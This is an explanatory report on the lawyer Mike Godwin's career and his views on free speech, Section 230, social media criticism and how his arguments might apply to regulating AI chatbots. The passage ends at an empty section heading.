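# Mike Godwin on free speech, internet law and regulating AI

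## Godwin's career and the law he helped to shape

Mike Godwin is an American lawyer and writer who has worked on the law of online speech since 1990. He was the first staff lawyer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group for computer users, and later the general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. He is best known for Godwin's law, a half-serious remark about Nazi comparisons in online arguments. He has published little on artificial intelligence. He made some remarks about automated moderation in 2018 and contributed a short piece to a 2024 feature, *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, in Reason, the libertarian magazine where he has been a contributing editor since 1994. His views on regulating AI therefore have to be inferred mostly from his arguments about the internet.

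### From a raid in Austin to the Supreme Court

On 1 March 1990 the US Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas. Agents took three computers, five hard disks, more than 300 floppy disks and the manuscript of a forthcoming book, according to EFF (2000). The equipment included the company's bulletin board system, a small online service that customers reached by telephone line, which held 162 private e-mails. Someone at the Secret Service read and deleted them. The agents were looking for a document about the 911 emergency telephone system that they thought might be on the premises. Neither Jackson nor his users were suspects, but he had to lay off nearly half his staff. Prosecutors dropped their case against a student who had published the document after it became clear, according to EFF (1990), that the same information was publicly available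 for less than $20.

Godwin was then in his last semester of law school at the University of Texas. He knew Jackson through local bulletin boards and helped publicize the raid. That summer Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, and the writer John Perry Barlow set up EFF with initial funding from Kapor and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to EFF's founding announcement. In November they hired Godwin as staff counsel and first full-time employee. Kapor wrote in EFF's newsletter, which he and Godwin edited, that the law should protect a bulletin board from seizure as strongly as it protects a printing press. Much of what Godwin argued over the next decade follows from that comparison.

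When EFF and Jackson sued the Secret Service in May 1991, Godwin predicted in EFF's announcement that the case would "establish the Constitutional dimension of electronic expression". Outside lawyers argued the case, and Godwin supervised EFF's sponsorship of it. In March 1993 Judge Sam Sparks ruled more narrowly, under two federal statutes, one protecting publishers' materials and the other stored e-mail. He awarded the company more than $50,000 and each of the users who had sued $1,000. An appeal asking the courts to treat the seizure of unread mail as an "interception" failed. Godwin still thought the victory had put police on notice, and the episode left him with a lasting suspicion of officials who act on a vague fear of a new medium.

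EFF supported some regulation in those years. It drafted a computer-crime bill for Massachusetts that would punish unauthorized access if the intruder intended damage and caused more than $10,000 of it. Godwin later chaired a committee of the state's Computer Crime Commission. The group also did not trust companies by default. An unsigned article in the same 1990 newsletter discussed Prodigy, an online service owned by Sears and IBM, whose editors vetted messages before posting them. The article warned of the danger in letting large corporations dictate the market for such services.

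By 1994 the fight had moved to pornography. After Carnegie Mellon University banned several newsgroups (public discussion boards on the network called Usenet) from its campus computers, Godwin gave a speech there, part of which Elon University has preserved. He said the Supreme Court had long held that press freedom belongs to "the lonely pamphleteer" as much as to the editors of a big newspaper, and that the Net put that theory into practice. The following year *Time* ran a cover story on a student's study that appeared to show the network was full of pornography, and Godwin was prominent among the critics who exposed the study's flaws. He then served as co-counsel to the plaintiffs in *Reno v. ACLU*, the challenge to the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law against indecent material online. His first book, *Cyber Rights* (1998), tells the story of these cases. The revised edition,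 *Cyber Rights: Defending Free Speech in the Digital Age* (2003), has chapters on libel, copyright and "fighting a cyberporn panic".

### Employers with a stake

Godwin left EFF after nine years. He reported on e-commerce law, worked for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and from 2005 held a research post at Yale, where one list of fellows named him as the Microsoft Fellow. In July 2007 he became general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, where his arguments matched his client's interests. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and the foundation could not run the site in its present form if it were liable for everything they wrote. Godwin disclosed his Wikimedia work in a July 2020 column for Techdirt, a technology-policy site, and wrote that "we depended on Section 230 a lot", referring to the statute that shields online services from most liability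 for what users post.

The best-known episode of his time there was a smaller dispute with the FBI, which demanded in July 2010 that Wikipedia take down an image of the bureau's seal, citing a law on official insignia. Godwin refused in a playful letter that called the FBI's reading of the law "idiosyncratic" and, "more importantly, incorrect", because Congress had aimed the statute at fake badges and other insignia meant to deceive. The seal stayed up. An intermediary (a company or charity that carries, hosts or finds other people's speech) can often protect lawful speech just by having a lawyer willing to write back, but few small forums have one.

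He left Wikimedia in October 2010, advised the media-development charity Internews for a time, and joined the R Street Institute in January 2015 as general counsel and director of innovation policy. R Street is a Washington think tank that raises donations to promote free markets and limited government, so it already had a position on regulation when he joined. In those years he published *The Splinters of Our Discontent* (2019), which argues against blaming social media for political ills, and adopted the idea that companies holding personal data owe their users duties like those a doctor or lawyer owes. The 2020 Techdirt column that discloses his Wikimedia work does not mention R Street.

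Godwin did not always follow the civil-liberties consensus. He had supported net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, since 2006. Yet he defended Wikipedia Zero, under which mobile carriers let customers use Wikipedia without data charges but still charged for other data. The digital-rights group Access Now accused Wikimedia of abandoning the open internet. Godwin thought that free access for poor users outweighed the breach of principle. He may well be right, but he was also defending a project of Wikimedia, his former employer.

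On 6 August 2020 President Trump issued an order banning "any transaction" with ByteDance, the parent company of the video app TikTok. Later that month Godwin and the Blackstone Law Group sued on behalf of Patrick Ryan, a TikTok employee. Ryan's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020) asked the court to block the order to the extent that it would stop TikTok from paying its roughly 1,500 American employees. Ryan's lawyers and TikTok both told CNN (2020) that the company had no part in the suit. *Mike Godwin, the Creator of Godwin's Law, Is Suing Trump*, by Elizabeth Nolan Brown of *Reason* (2020), gives his reasons. Godwin told her that he had asked TikTok's critics what harm they actually feared, and many had looked at him as if the answer were obvious. "I know what moral panics look like," he said; "they look kind of like this."

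The government soon told the court that it would not use the order to stop wages, and President Biden revoked it in June 2021. That same month Godwin went to work for TikTok as a director in trust and safety, the department that polices content and conduct, and he stayed for a year. Nothing suggests that anyone had promised him the job when he sued. His remark that there was "no actual evidence" of anyone misusing TikTok's data has aged badly, though. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had pulled the data of American journalists to hunt for leaks. Godwin had also told Brown that individual rights might beat a president's claim of national security, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an Act of Congress forcing ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned, on just such grounds. (A statute is a stronger thing than the order he was fighting in 2020, so the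 ruling does not show that he would have lost.)

Godwin has been policy and privacy lead at Anonym since October 2022, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Mike Godwin* page. The Internet Society's *Mike Godwin* page, which dates from his time on its board, still lists him as a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, but R Street's own *Mike Godwin* page lists him as a former one. AdExchanger's *Mozilla Acquires Anonym, A Privacy Tech Startup* reports that two former executives of Meta, Facebook's parent, founded Anonym in 2022, and that it uses privacy-protecting techniques to target advertisements and measure their effect. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, bought the company in 2024, and its *Introducing Anonym* describes advertising as critical to free online services. Strict rules on personal data would presumably bring Anonym customers, while a ban on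 targeted advertising would leave it with much less to sell. Godwin had argued for duties of care over personal data before he took the post.

### Godwin's law

Godwin introduced his law on Usenet in 1990: "As an online discussion grows longer, the probability of a comparison involving Nazis or ..." In a *Washington Post* essay of December 2023, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Comparing Trump to Hitler*, he called it a "pseudoscientific postulate", and simple arithmetic shows why. If each post independently has a small chance *p* of containing such a comparison, the chance that a thread of *n* posts contains at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$, which approaches one as the thread grows for any *p* above zero. The same would be true of comparisons with Napoleon. If one post in ten thousand contains a Nazi comparison, a thread needs about 6,900 posts to have an even chance of including one, and hardly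 any threads get that long. The law is therefore consistent with the findings of Harvard researchers who, according to the *Godwin's law* page of Kris Yotam's wiki, looked at Reddit in 2021 and found no meaningful frequency of Nazi comparisons.

Godwin intended his law to discourage gratuitous Nazi comparisons, not to predict them. He had noticed how often people brought up Hitler in online arguments, and he thought the habit trivialized the Holocaust. In *Wired* in 1994, he described the law as a "counter-meme", a meme being an idea that spreads by imitation. He posted it in discussions wherever he saw a gratuitous Nazi comparison, and other people began to repeat it, until anyone making such a comparison could expect someone to cite the law in reply. This happened without moderators deleting posts or closing accounts. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mike Godwin* page presents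 the law as an attempt to promote more thoughtful dialogue.

Godwin's law caught on well enough to enter the *Oxford English Dictionary* in 2012. Many people now use it as a rule that whoever mentions Hitler has lost the argument. That rule would shut out careful comparisons as well as glib ones, which shows that social pressure, though gentler than censorship, is just as hard to target. Godwin rejects that use. His 2023 essay was headlined "Yes, it's okay to compare Trump to Hitler. Don't let me stop you," and Fea (2023) shared it with his own readers in *Mike Godwin gives us permission to compare Trump to Hitler*.

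### Who answers for other people's words

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging "the freedom of speech, or of the press", and the courts hold states, cities and public officials to the same rule. It does not bind private parties. Godwin could appeal to the principle of a free press in 1994, but Carnegie Mellon is a private university, so no student could have sued it under the First Amendment for dropping a newsgroup. For the same reason, Facebook may delete a lawful post. Cases are harder when officials press a company to delete speech. The Supreme Court's cases allow government to persuade an intermediary but not to coerce one, as Mike Masnick explained in June 2026 on Techdirt's *1st amendment* page.

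A lawsuit between private citizens can raise a First Amendment question too, because a court that awards damages for somebody's words is using the power of the state. Defamation, a false statement of fact that injures a reputation, is the usual example. The speaker is often anonymous or penniless, so the injured party looks for someone else to sue.

The Supreme Court addressed a version of this problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller under an ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, whether or not the owner knew what was in it. The Court struck the ordinance down, reasoning that a bookseller who could be jailed for any obscene book on the shelves would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose many lawful books as well as obscene ones. *Smith* concerned criminal law, but American defamation law made a similar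 distinction. A publisher, who chooses and edits the words, is liable for them as the author is, while a distributor such as a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York applied this scheme to an online service. CompuServe carried a daily newsletter of media gossip that an outside firm wrote and uploaded, and a rival business claimed the newsletter had defamed it. CompuServe had not reviewed the text before it went up. The judge drew on *Smith*, compared the service to a library or newsstand, and threw out the claim because CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

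Prodigy fared worse in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). The brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued after an unknown user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused it of fraud in 1994. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service, with content guidelines, screening software and volunteers who could remove posts. A New York state judge held that these efforts made it a publisher, although Prodigy protested that nobody could review some 60,000 messages a day by hand. Godwin thinks the judge "drastically misread both prior caselaw and the facts". The two rulings together gave online services a perverse incentive to ignore their users' posts, because a service that tried to clean them up risked losing a distributor's legal protection.

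In 1996 Congress put two nearly opposite ideas into the same part of one statute. The Senate's contribution, the Communications Decency Act, threatened up to two years in prison for making "indecent" or "patently offensive" material available to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The Court found the terms vague. It also found that, because speakers online could rarely tell a child from an adult, the ban would silence much that adults had a right to say and read, when parents could use filtering software instead. The government had asked for the looser standard that lets it regulate broadcasters. The Court refused, partly because the internet has no shortage of channels, and observed that through web pages and newsgroups any individual "can become a pamphleteer". Godwin had made nearly the same argument at Carnegie Mellon.

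Section 230 came from the House, where Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote it to undo *Stratton Oakmont*. Nobody had challenged it in *Reno*, and it survived. Under its basic rule, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A companion clause protects services that remove material in good faith, so they no longer lose their protection by moderating.

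Suppose a user of a gardening forum writes, falsely, that a named local landscaper steals his clients' deposits. The landscaper can sue the user, but Section 230 prevents him from suing the forum, even if its moderators delete other posts every day and even if they left this one up after he wrote to them about it. A federal appeals court settled that last point in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Godwin likes to compare such a forum to a restaurant, whose owner is not liable for slander at one of the tables. The comparison holds for the ordinary case, but Section 230 gives the forum more protection than the older law gave a distributor, since a bookshop that kept selling a libel after a warning could be liable.

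Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual-property law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. More important for this report, it covers only what *another* "information content provider" supplied, and it defines that term as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content. If the forum's owner adds a sentence of her own falsely saying that the landscaper has a criminal record, he can sue her for it.

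## His case against blaming social media

Godwin published *The Splinters of Our Discontent* in May 2019, about three years into the techlash, the turn of public and political opinion against large technology companies. Critics were blaming Facebook and Twitter for Donald Trump's election, Britain's vote to leave the European Union and depression among the young. Godwin thought they were blaming the wrong thing. In *How To Fix Social Media and Democracy*, a Reason podcast about the book, he argues that social media isn't broken, though companies and users need clearer terms of engagement. He argues that American democracy is in disarray, for reasons that go back to the country's founding.

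He had worked out much of this in essays for Techdirt from November 2017 onward. One series, *Everything That's Wrong With Social Media Companies*, answers nine complaints in turn.

### The same fears every time

Godwin observes that people greet each new mass medium as wonderful and then decide that it is terrible. He compares the complaints about Facebook to 20th-century attacks on television and comic books, 19th-century attacks on dime novels and 17th-century attacks on the theater, and asks why this medium should doom us when none of the others did. His main example is *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), in which the journalist Vance Packard exposed advertisers who studied how consumers behaved instead of asking them what they wanted, and who aimed their advertisements at unconscious desires. Godwin thinks an advertising executive in 1957 would have found nothing strange in what critics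 now say about Facebook. Packard also spent part of his book asking whether the techniques worked, and allowed that their inventors might have oversold them.

Godwin's own historical example is only partly reassuring. In a June 2018 essay, he imagines the first critics of the printing press. The optimists expect learning to spread, while the pessimists expect false reports, revolutions and religious schisms. Godwin adds that both were right. Europe survived print, but it was reasonable to fear in 1500 that cheap books would help split the Church.

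Later media did not settle down by themselves either. The New Atlantis' *How to Fix Social Media* says that new media a century ago brought fake news, privacy troubles and fights over censorship, and it credits American democracy with taming them. Zuckerman (2019), in *Beyond the Vast Wasteland*, makes a similar point about television. Newton Minow, the chief broadcasting regulator, condemned American television in 1961 but also described what it could become, and Congress passed the Public Broadcasting Act in 1967. Old complaints about media can still be correct, and they sometimes lead to something useful.

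Godwin next defends persuasion against Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against manipulative technology. Harris said in a 2017 talk that a phone notification "schedules you to have thoughts that maybe you didn't intend to have". Godwin replies that all communication does that. He argues that nobody can unread a sentence, and that a writer who studies how to make words memorable is not attacking anyone's free will. Harris also holds that persuasion is ethical only when the persuader and the persuaded have the same goals. Godwin answers that people sometimes need to hear what they would rather not believe, and that a network built on Harris's rule might well produce more "filter bubbles", feeds that show people only views they already hold. This objection seems right, and it is a serious problem for Harris's rule.

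Godwin is less convincing on advertising. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, wanted the company to drop advertisements and charge a subscription. Godwin treats this as a complaint about advertising in general, and so about capitalism. But unlike the owner of a billboard, Facebook can test many versions of an advertisement on one person to find the one that holds her attention. Godwin noticed a similar difference when he reviewed *Antisocial Media* by Siva Vaidhyanathan, a scholar and an old friend. From the book he learned about Custom Audiences, a Facebook tool that let a political campaign upload e-mail addresses, aim an advertisement at as few as twenty people and discourage them from voting. The advertisement then vanished before anyone could debate it. Godwin called this "fundamentally new and disturbing". If it is, pointing out that advertisers have always tried to influence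 us does not defend it.

He also objects that Harris and McNamee look for cases that confirm their theory when they should look for evidence that would refute it, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended. Some of the evidence he cites does count against them. A 2016 study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* linked social networks and search engines to a wider ideological distance between individuals, but also to more exposure to material from the side each person liked less. Depressed people do seem to use social media more, but they may be looking for distraction, as earlier generations did in novels and television. He calls "addiction" an attractive metaphor. He set his own iPhone to display only gray to try one of the proposed cures.

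Godwin tells readers not to take him as arguing that social media "definitely aren't causing or magnifying harms", and adds, "I can't claim to know for certain." By the summer of 2018 he had shown that the critics had not proved their case, but he needed a different kind of evidence to say that the fault lay in American democracy.

### Four million stories

Godwin found support for his case in *Network Propaganda* (2018), by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts. Techdirt published his review of it in January 2019 as *The Splinters Of Our Discontent*, a title it shares with his own book.

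Benkler and his colleagues collected about four million online stories about the 2016 election and national politics, most of them from 2015 to 2017. They used Media Cloud, a system built at Harvard and MIT, to trace where stories began, which sites linked to one another, and how people shared the stories on Facebook and Twitter. This let them map which outlets clustered together. "The data was not what we expected," Benkler wrote. For a time he had thought the Russians might really be responsible.

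The map was lopsided, with outlets on the right forming an insular cluster around Fox News and Breitbart, where rumors spread easily but corrections did not. All other outlets, from the center-right *Wall Street Journal* to sites well to the left, belonged to one large network centered on professional journalism. A left-wing site that wanted readers from that network could not get away with inventing stories. But in trying to look objective, the mainstream press often amplified false stories from the right.

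The asymmetry matters because left and right were using the same Facebook. If the platform alone made groups of people closed and credulous, it should have done so on both sides. Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella had also described a self-protective conservative enclave in their book about the radio host Rush Limbaugh, published in 2008, when most Americans were not yet on Facebook. Together these findings make a good case against explanations based on technology alone.

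They make a weaker case for clearing the platforms. A drug that harms only patients with weak hearts is still unsafe, and Facebook could likewise have made an existing weakness in right-wing media worse. Counting links and shares shows what circulated, but reveals little about what readers believed or how they voted. An advertisement that twenty people see before it vanishes would hardly appear in those counts. Because the 2016 election was close, several things may each have been necessary to the result. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent whose book Godwin reviewed with approval, thinks Trump needed the Russian campaign, the investigation of Hillary Clinton's e-mails and some luck to win.

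Benkler and his co-authors still supported new government rules on political advertising. They also wanted companies to disclose data, because they thought nobody should depend on Facebook for all the evidence about Facebook. Godwin agreed with them.

Others still reach the opposite conclusion. *Governing Babel* (Wihbey, 2026) places the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 among dangerous events "connected in some deep sense by social media" and by hands-off communications rules. Godwin's demand for a testable claim is fair here, because nearly everyone who stayed at home used social media too, just as the rioters did.

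### The free-speech triangle

Godwin had usually sided with those who feared that pressure on platforms would turn them into censors. By November 2018, after two years of what he called "slow-motion train wrecks", he had decided that treating the debate as two-sided was a mistake, and he said so in a three-part series, *Our Bipolar Free-Speech Disorder And How To Fix It*. His alternative came from Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor whose theories also underlie the book, according to R Street's *Splinters of Our Discontent*. Balkin draws online speech as a triangle, with governments at one corner, platforms and other internet companies at another, and users and the traditional press at the third.

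Suppose a woman posts a video of police beating protesters. An official calls the platform and mentions a bill that would make platforms liable for inflammatory material. That afternoon the platform deletes the video and tells her that it broke the terms of service. Because she doesn't know about the call, the company seems to her to be biased against people with her politics. She asks her representative to regulate it, and if he tries, he will give the official a stronger threat to use against platforms.

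A lawyer who looks only for a contest between citizen and state will find no statute or prosecution to challenge. Balkin describes the official's call as "new-school" speech regulation, because the old-school method would have been to prosecute the woman herself. He describes the deletion as private governance. The platform could have refused, but it had less reason to resist than a newspaper defending its reporters, because a platform with a billion users loses almost nothing when it drops one video.

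Balkin proposes three reforms: rules that promote competition and ban discrimination by payment systems and basic internet services, fair procedures for users whose posts a platform removes, and a duty on companies that hold personal data to act as "information fiduciaries". The fair procedures would help the woman only if they required the platform to tell her about the call. Godwin adds that governments should join companies and users in forums as one interested party among several, because a government with its own reasons to suppress speech cannot be a neutral referee.

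The triangle is good at exposing hidden pressure, but it doesn't show whether the pressure was justified. If the video had revealed the home address of a witness in a murder trial, the diagram would look the same, but most people would want the official to call. Companies can also be pressured to leave posts up. Noema's *Building A Prosocial Media Ecosystem* describes Meta as changing its moderation policies in ways that appear to match the Trump administration's priorities. A person can also accept the model without favoring light regulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Regulate (and Not Regulate) Social Media*, Balkin himself wants regulation to give the companies incentives to become responsible and trustworthy institutions.

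### Who can afford to moderate

Godwin's practical objection to moderation duties is that they protect the companies they are meant to discipline. Moderation requires people as well as expensive software because, as Godwin put it in 2018, "AI filters make stupid decisions, including false positives". (A false positive is a harmless post that the filter flags.) Unlike Facebook, a new rival cannot pay for both. A moderation system costing $10 million a year would cost ten cents a user for a network of 100 million people and $100 a user for a network of 100,000. A small network could use a smaller system, but it would still need software, a lawyer and someone to answer complaints at night.

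Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by exempting small or simple services. Harvard Ash Center's *Sunset and Renew*, which favors repealing Section 230, proposes to distinguish ordinary service providers from platforms that arrange posts to maximize engagement. It argues that the two are easy to tell apart because platforms openly sell that kind of curation. A start-up with a ranked feed would still not be exempt. But Facebook became dominant without any general duty to moderate, so having no such duty doesn't keep a market open to competitors either.

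Automated moderation has improved since 2018 but still makes mistakes. Filters then mostly compared words and images with known examples, whereas a current language model can read a post along with the surrounding conversation and the platform's written rules. When Meta relaxed its policies in January 2025, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, and said it would stop scanning automatically for minor violations and wait for users to report them. That estimate predates the newest models, but even a filter that errs once in a thousand posts will make 100,000 mistakes on 100 million. Better models also won't settle many disputes, because people disagree about what should be removed.

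If a start-up can rent a good filtering model cheaply, incumbents lose some of their advantage, which weakens one of Godwin's arguments. But cheap, effective filters also make it much easier for a government to demand that platforms check posts before publication. That strengthens his warning that such checks turn platforms into gatekeepers, as Prodigy's editors were.

### Addictive design in court

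In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury gave Godwin's critics their biggest victory so far. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that they had damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and Google negligent and liable for failing to warn users, and awarded $6 million, according to DiResta's *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts*. The case centred on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and the irregular rewards of notifications. In New Mexico another jury found that Meta had misled users about safety. DiResta says the two cases raise questions that are not about user speech. Her view is striking because a bookseller's catalogue lists her as co-author, with Godwin and Duan, of *The Splinters of Our Discontent* (2019).

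Section 230 should have been an obstacle, since it stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* explains that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided both the statute and the First Amendment by treating the apps as defectively designed goods. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube did the same within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor who supports Section 230, told Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* that the trials might end up "entirely vaporized".

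Whatever the appeal courts decide, the case exposes a gap in Godwin's reply to Harris. Autoplay removes the moment when a viewer would have decided whether to continue, rather than putting an idea into her head, so an argument about the nature of communication hardly applies to it. He could fairly answer that nobody scrolls for hours through boring posts, so a court cannot entirely separate the design from the speech it delivers.

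Meta's internal documents are harder for Godwin to answer. In *Why the Verdict on Social Media Defective Design Harming Children*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thinks the jury got the law wrong but calls the evidence damning, because the documents showed that Meta knew Instagram was harming adolescents and kept targeting them. When Godwin complained in 2018 that the critics had no rigorous evidence, some of what they lacked was inside the company.

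One verdict about one young woman is weak evidence about teenagers in general. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Google lawyer on YouTube*, reported that Google's lawyer denied both that YouTube was social media and that there was any addiction. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* draws on Katelyn Jetelina, who writes a newsletter on public health, and Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, to argue that social media is not inherently harmful to children but is a real problem for a small group of them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt believes the damage is far wider. If Jetelina and Nesi are right, Godwin was justified in resisting talk of mass mind control, but a small group can still include many children, since even one percent of 20 million teenagers is 200,000.

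### Media that answer back

Politicians have begun to treat chatbots like social media. In April 2026 Wab Kinew, the premier of Manitoba, promised to ban both for children, without saying which children or how. Geist (2026) calls the policy a terrible idea, particularly where it extends to chatbots. The journalist Jeff Jarvis had already claimed that AI, like the internet and social media, is the victim of a moral panic, according to the Kirkus review of *The Web We Weave*. Godwin's own argument draws on past panics about social media, and applying it to chatbots is an inference.

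Part of Godwin's argument also applies well to chatbots. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, just as depression may lead people to Facebook, so a correlation between heavy use and unhappiness would not show which came first. Anyone who says that chatbots damage their users should be able to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

The historical comparison is much weaker for chatbots. Books, plays, comics and television programs offer the same thing to a whole audience, and even a personalized Facebook feed consists mostly of what other people have written. A chatbot writes for one person, responds to what she has just said, and can change its approach when she resists. Godwin wanted critical readers and open debate to deal with bad speech, but outsiders cannot challenge what a chatbot says in a conversation they never see. He objected to Custom Audiences because a message could reach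 twenty people and disappear unexamined, and a private chat reaches only one person.

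## Section 230 and liability for what a chatbot says

A chatbot's false accusation in a private chat can harm someone even if only one person reads it, such as a prospective employer. Whether the victim can sue the chatbot's maker depends first on Section 230, which Godwin defended in Slate, Techdirt and elsewhere between 2017 and 2020. He was writing about forums and social networks, and he appears to have published nothing on whether the statute covers generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound on request.

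### Forums, FedEx and Backpage

Godwin told Yahoo News, in *Why killing a law that shields tech companies*, that Section 230 was meant to protect independent forums and that "none of us anticipated that Facebook would exist". His usual example is Wikipedia, which is funded mainly by individual donations. Critics often call the law a gift to Facebook and Google, but civil-liberties groups backed the bill in 1995, three years before Google existed, as Godwin and his R Street colleague Zach Graves noted in Techdirt's *Yes, You Can Believe In Internet Freedom Without Being A Shill* (2017). Those groups can hardly have been acting for Google, though the law may still suit Google better than it suits the public.

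In 2017, Congress was considering the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), a bill aimed at Backpage, a classified-advertising site that traffickers used. Techdirt's article that year, *Section 230 Matters. Congress Needs To Be Reminded Of That*, quotes Godwin comparing the bill to making FedEx liable for anything illegal it carried, "even where it's ignorant of the infraction". But anyone could read Backpage's advertisements, unlike the contents of a sealed parcel, which FedEx cannot see.

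Godwin had a better argument by March 2018, when the House combined SESTA with its own bill, FOSTA. An earlier version of FOSTA had covered only services that intended to facilitate trafficking, and he thought it would do less harm. In R Street's *Why Internet advocates are against the anti–sex trafficking bill*, he explained the "moderator's dilemma" that the combined bill would create. A start-up that looks for illegal posts may acquire the knowledge that makes it liable, so it will be tempted either to delete anything risky or to stop looking.

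Congress passed the bill, and Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days. Federal agents seized Backpage that April, shortly before the president signed the new law. That timing supports Godwin's claim that prosecutors already had the powers they needed. The old law served victims less well, because a federal appeals court had held in 2016 that Section 230 blocked their civil suits against Backpage. Godwin wrote in *Should Big Tech be held more liable for the content* that Section 230 "almost certainly" did not protect the site, given what had since emerged about its role in originating the advertisements.

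### Trump, Thomas and the bookshop

In May 2020, after Twitter attached fact-checking links to some of President Trump's tweets, Trump signed an executive order against social media companies and demanded the repeal of Section 230. Godwin replied in the Slate article *The Trump-Twitter War Shows That Section 230 Can Work Beautifully* (2020) that Twitter had done just what the law was meant to allow. Republicans wanted platforms to be neutral, like telephone companies, and Democrats wanted them to behave more like publishers. Godwin preferred to compare them to the bookshop in *Smith*, which is free to choose its stock. He added that without Section 230 Twitter would probably have felt compelled to censor Trump entirely.

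A more serious challenge came that October from Justice Clarence Thomas. He agreed with the Supreme Court's decision not to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, but wrote separately that the Court should reconsider the breadth of Section 230 "in an appropriate case", as Law & Crime reported. According to Techdirt's *Clarence Thomas Doesn't Like Section 230, Adding To His Anti-Free Speech Legacy* (2020), his main argument was that Congress had not meant to abolish the liability of distributors who know what they are distributing, as *Zeran* had held it did. Godwin responded in Slate with *Clarence Thomas Is Begging Someone to Sue Over Conservatives' Most-Hated Internet Law*.

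Godwin's own history of the statute partly supports Thomas. He says Congress designed the statute to write *Smith* and *Cubby* into law, and *Cubby* had left that liability in place. But Cox and Wyden have long said that the *Zeran* court read their law correctly. There is also a good practical reason to keep the broader protection, because anyone can send a complaint. If that were enough to make a review site liable, a restaurant could get rid of a bad review by calling it false, since the site would rarely risk a lawsuit to keep one review. The Supreme Court later took a Section 230 case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, but sent it back in 2023 without interpreting the statute.

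### Franks's objections

That December Godwin debated Mary Anne Franks, a law professor then at the University of Miami, and Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230. Slate published the exchange as *Three Legal Scholars Debate the Internet Law That Everyone Seems to Hate Right Now* (2020). Franks agreed with Godwin that the law does not require platforms to be neutral, but she objected to its effect on victims. Even if Congress made it a federal crime to publish someone's intimate pictures without consent, she said, Section 230 would still bar the victim's civil suit against the site. Congress did create that crime in 2025, in the Take It Down Act, which also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. Franks proposed to limit Section 230's protection to speech, since much of what people do online is not speech, and to deny it to intermediaries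 that show "deliberate indifference to unlawful conduct".

Godwin answered that #MeToo and Black Lives Matter had needed Section 230's protection. A platform that could be liable for a woman's accusation against a powerful man would be inclined to delete it. This is a strong argument against full repeal, but a weaker one against Franks's second proposal, because a site that hosts an accusation in good faith is not obviously indifferent. Much would depend on who had to prove indifference, and how early in the case. The only reform Godwin volunteered was for Congress to say more clearly, in the statute's findings, that it expects services to make choices about content.

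They also disagreed about the effects of repeal. Franks expected a flood of frivolous suits but thought courts would throw most of them out because the First Amendment would still apply. "Only big companies can afford to defend a lot," Godwin replied. Kosseff agreed that many of the cases platforms win under Section 230 would fail anyway, and said the statute mainly saves platforms the expense of defending them on other grounds.

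That saving shrank in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. A service can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case, but immunity from suit would normally have let it appeal at once if the judge refused. Masnick objected in Techdirt that the whole point of the law was to get bad cases dismissed as early as possible.

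### Cox's three questions

Godwin was equally clear that the protection covers other people's words, not a service's own. When Cox testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2020, Godwin (2020) likened the occasion to having James Madison explain the Bill of Rights. Cox reduced the statute to three rules. A service is liable for anything unlawful in content it creates. If someone else creates the content, that person is liable. If the service did anything to develop what someone else created, even in part, both are liable.

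The third question is hard because "develop" could cover almost anything. Cox told the senators that a platform that reviews and edits a particular post loses its protection for that post. Courts have generally been more lenient. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, the Ninth Circuit held that a service develops content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. It lost its protection for those questions but kept it for a box in which users wrote whatever they liked. Under that test, a forum owner keeps the protection after correcting the spelling in a libelous post, but loses it by adding to the libel, for example by inserting the word "convicted".

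Cox (2020) acknowledged in a law-review article that some courts had protected platforms that "seem complicit in illegal behavior". Godwin and Graves had suggested in 2017 that Congress might look at clarifying the standard because the appeals courts disagreed about it.

### Four ways to libel a landscaper

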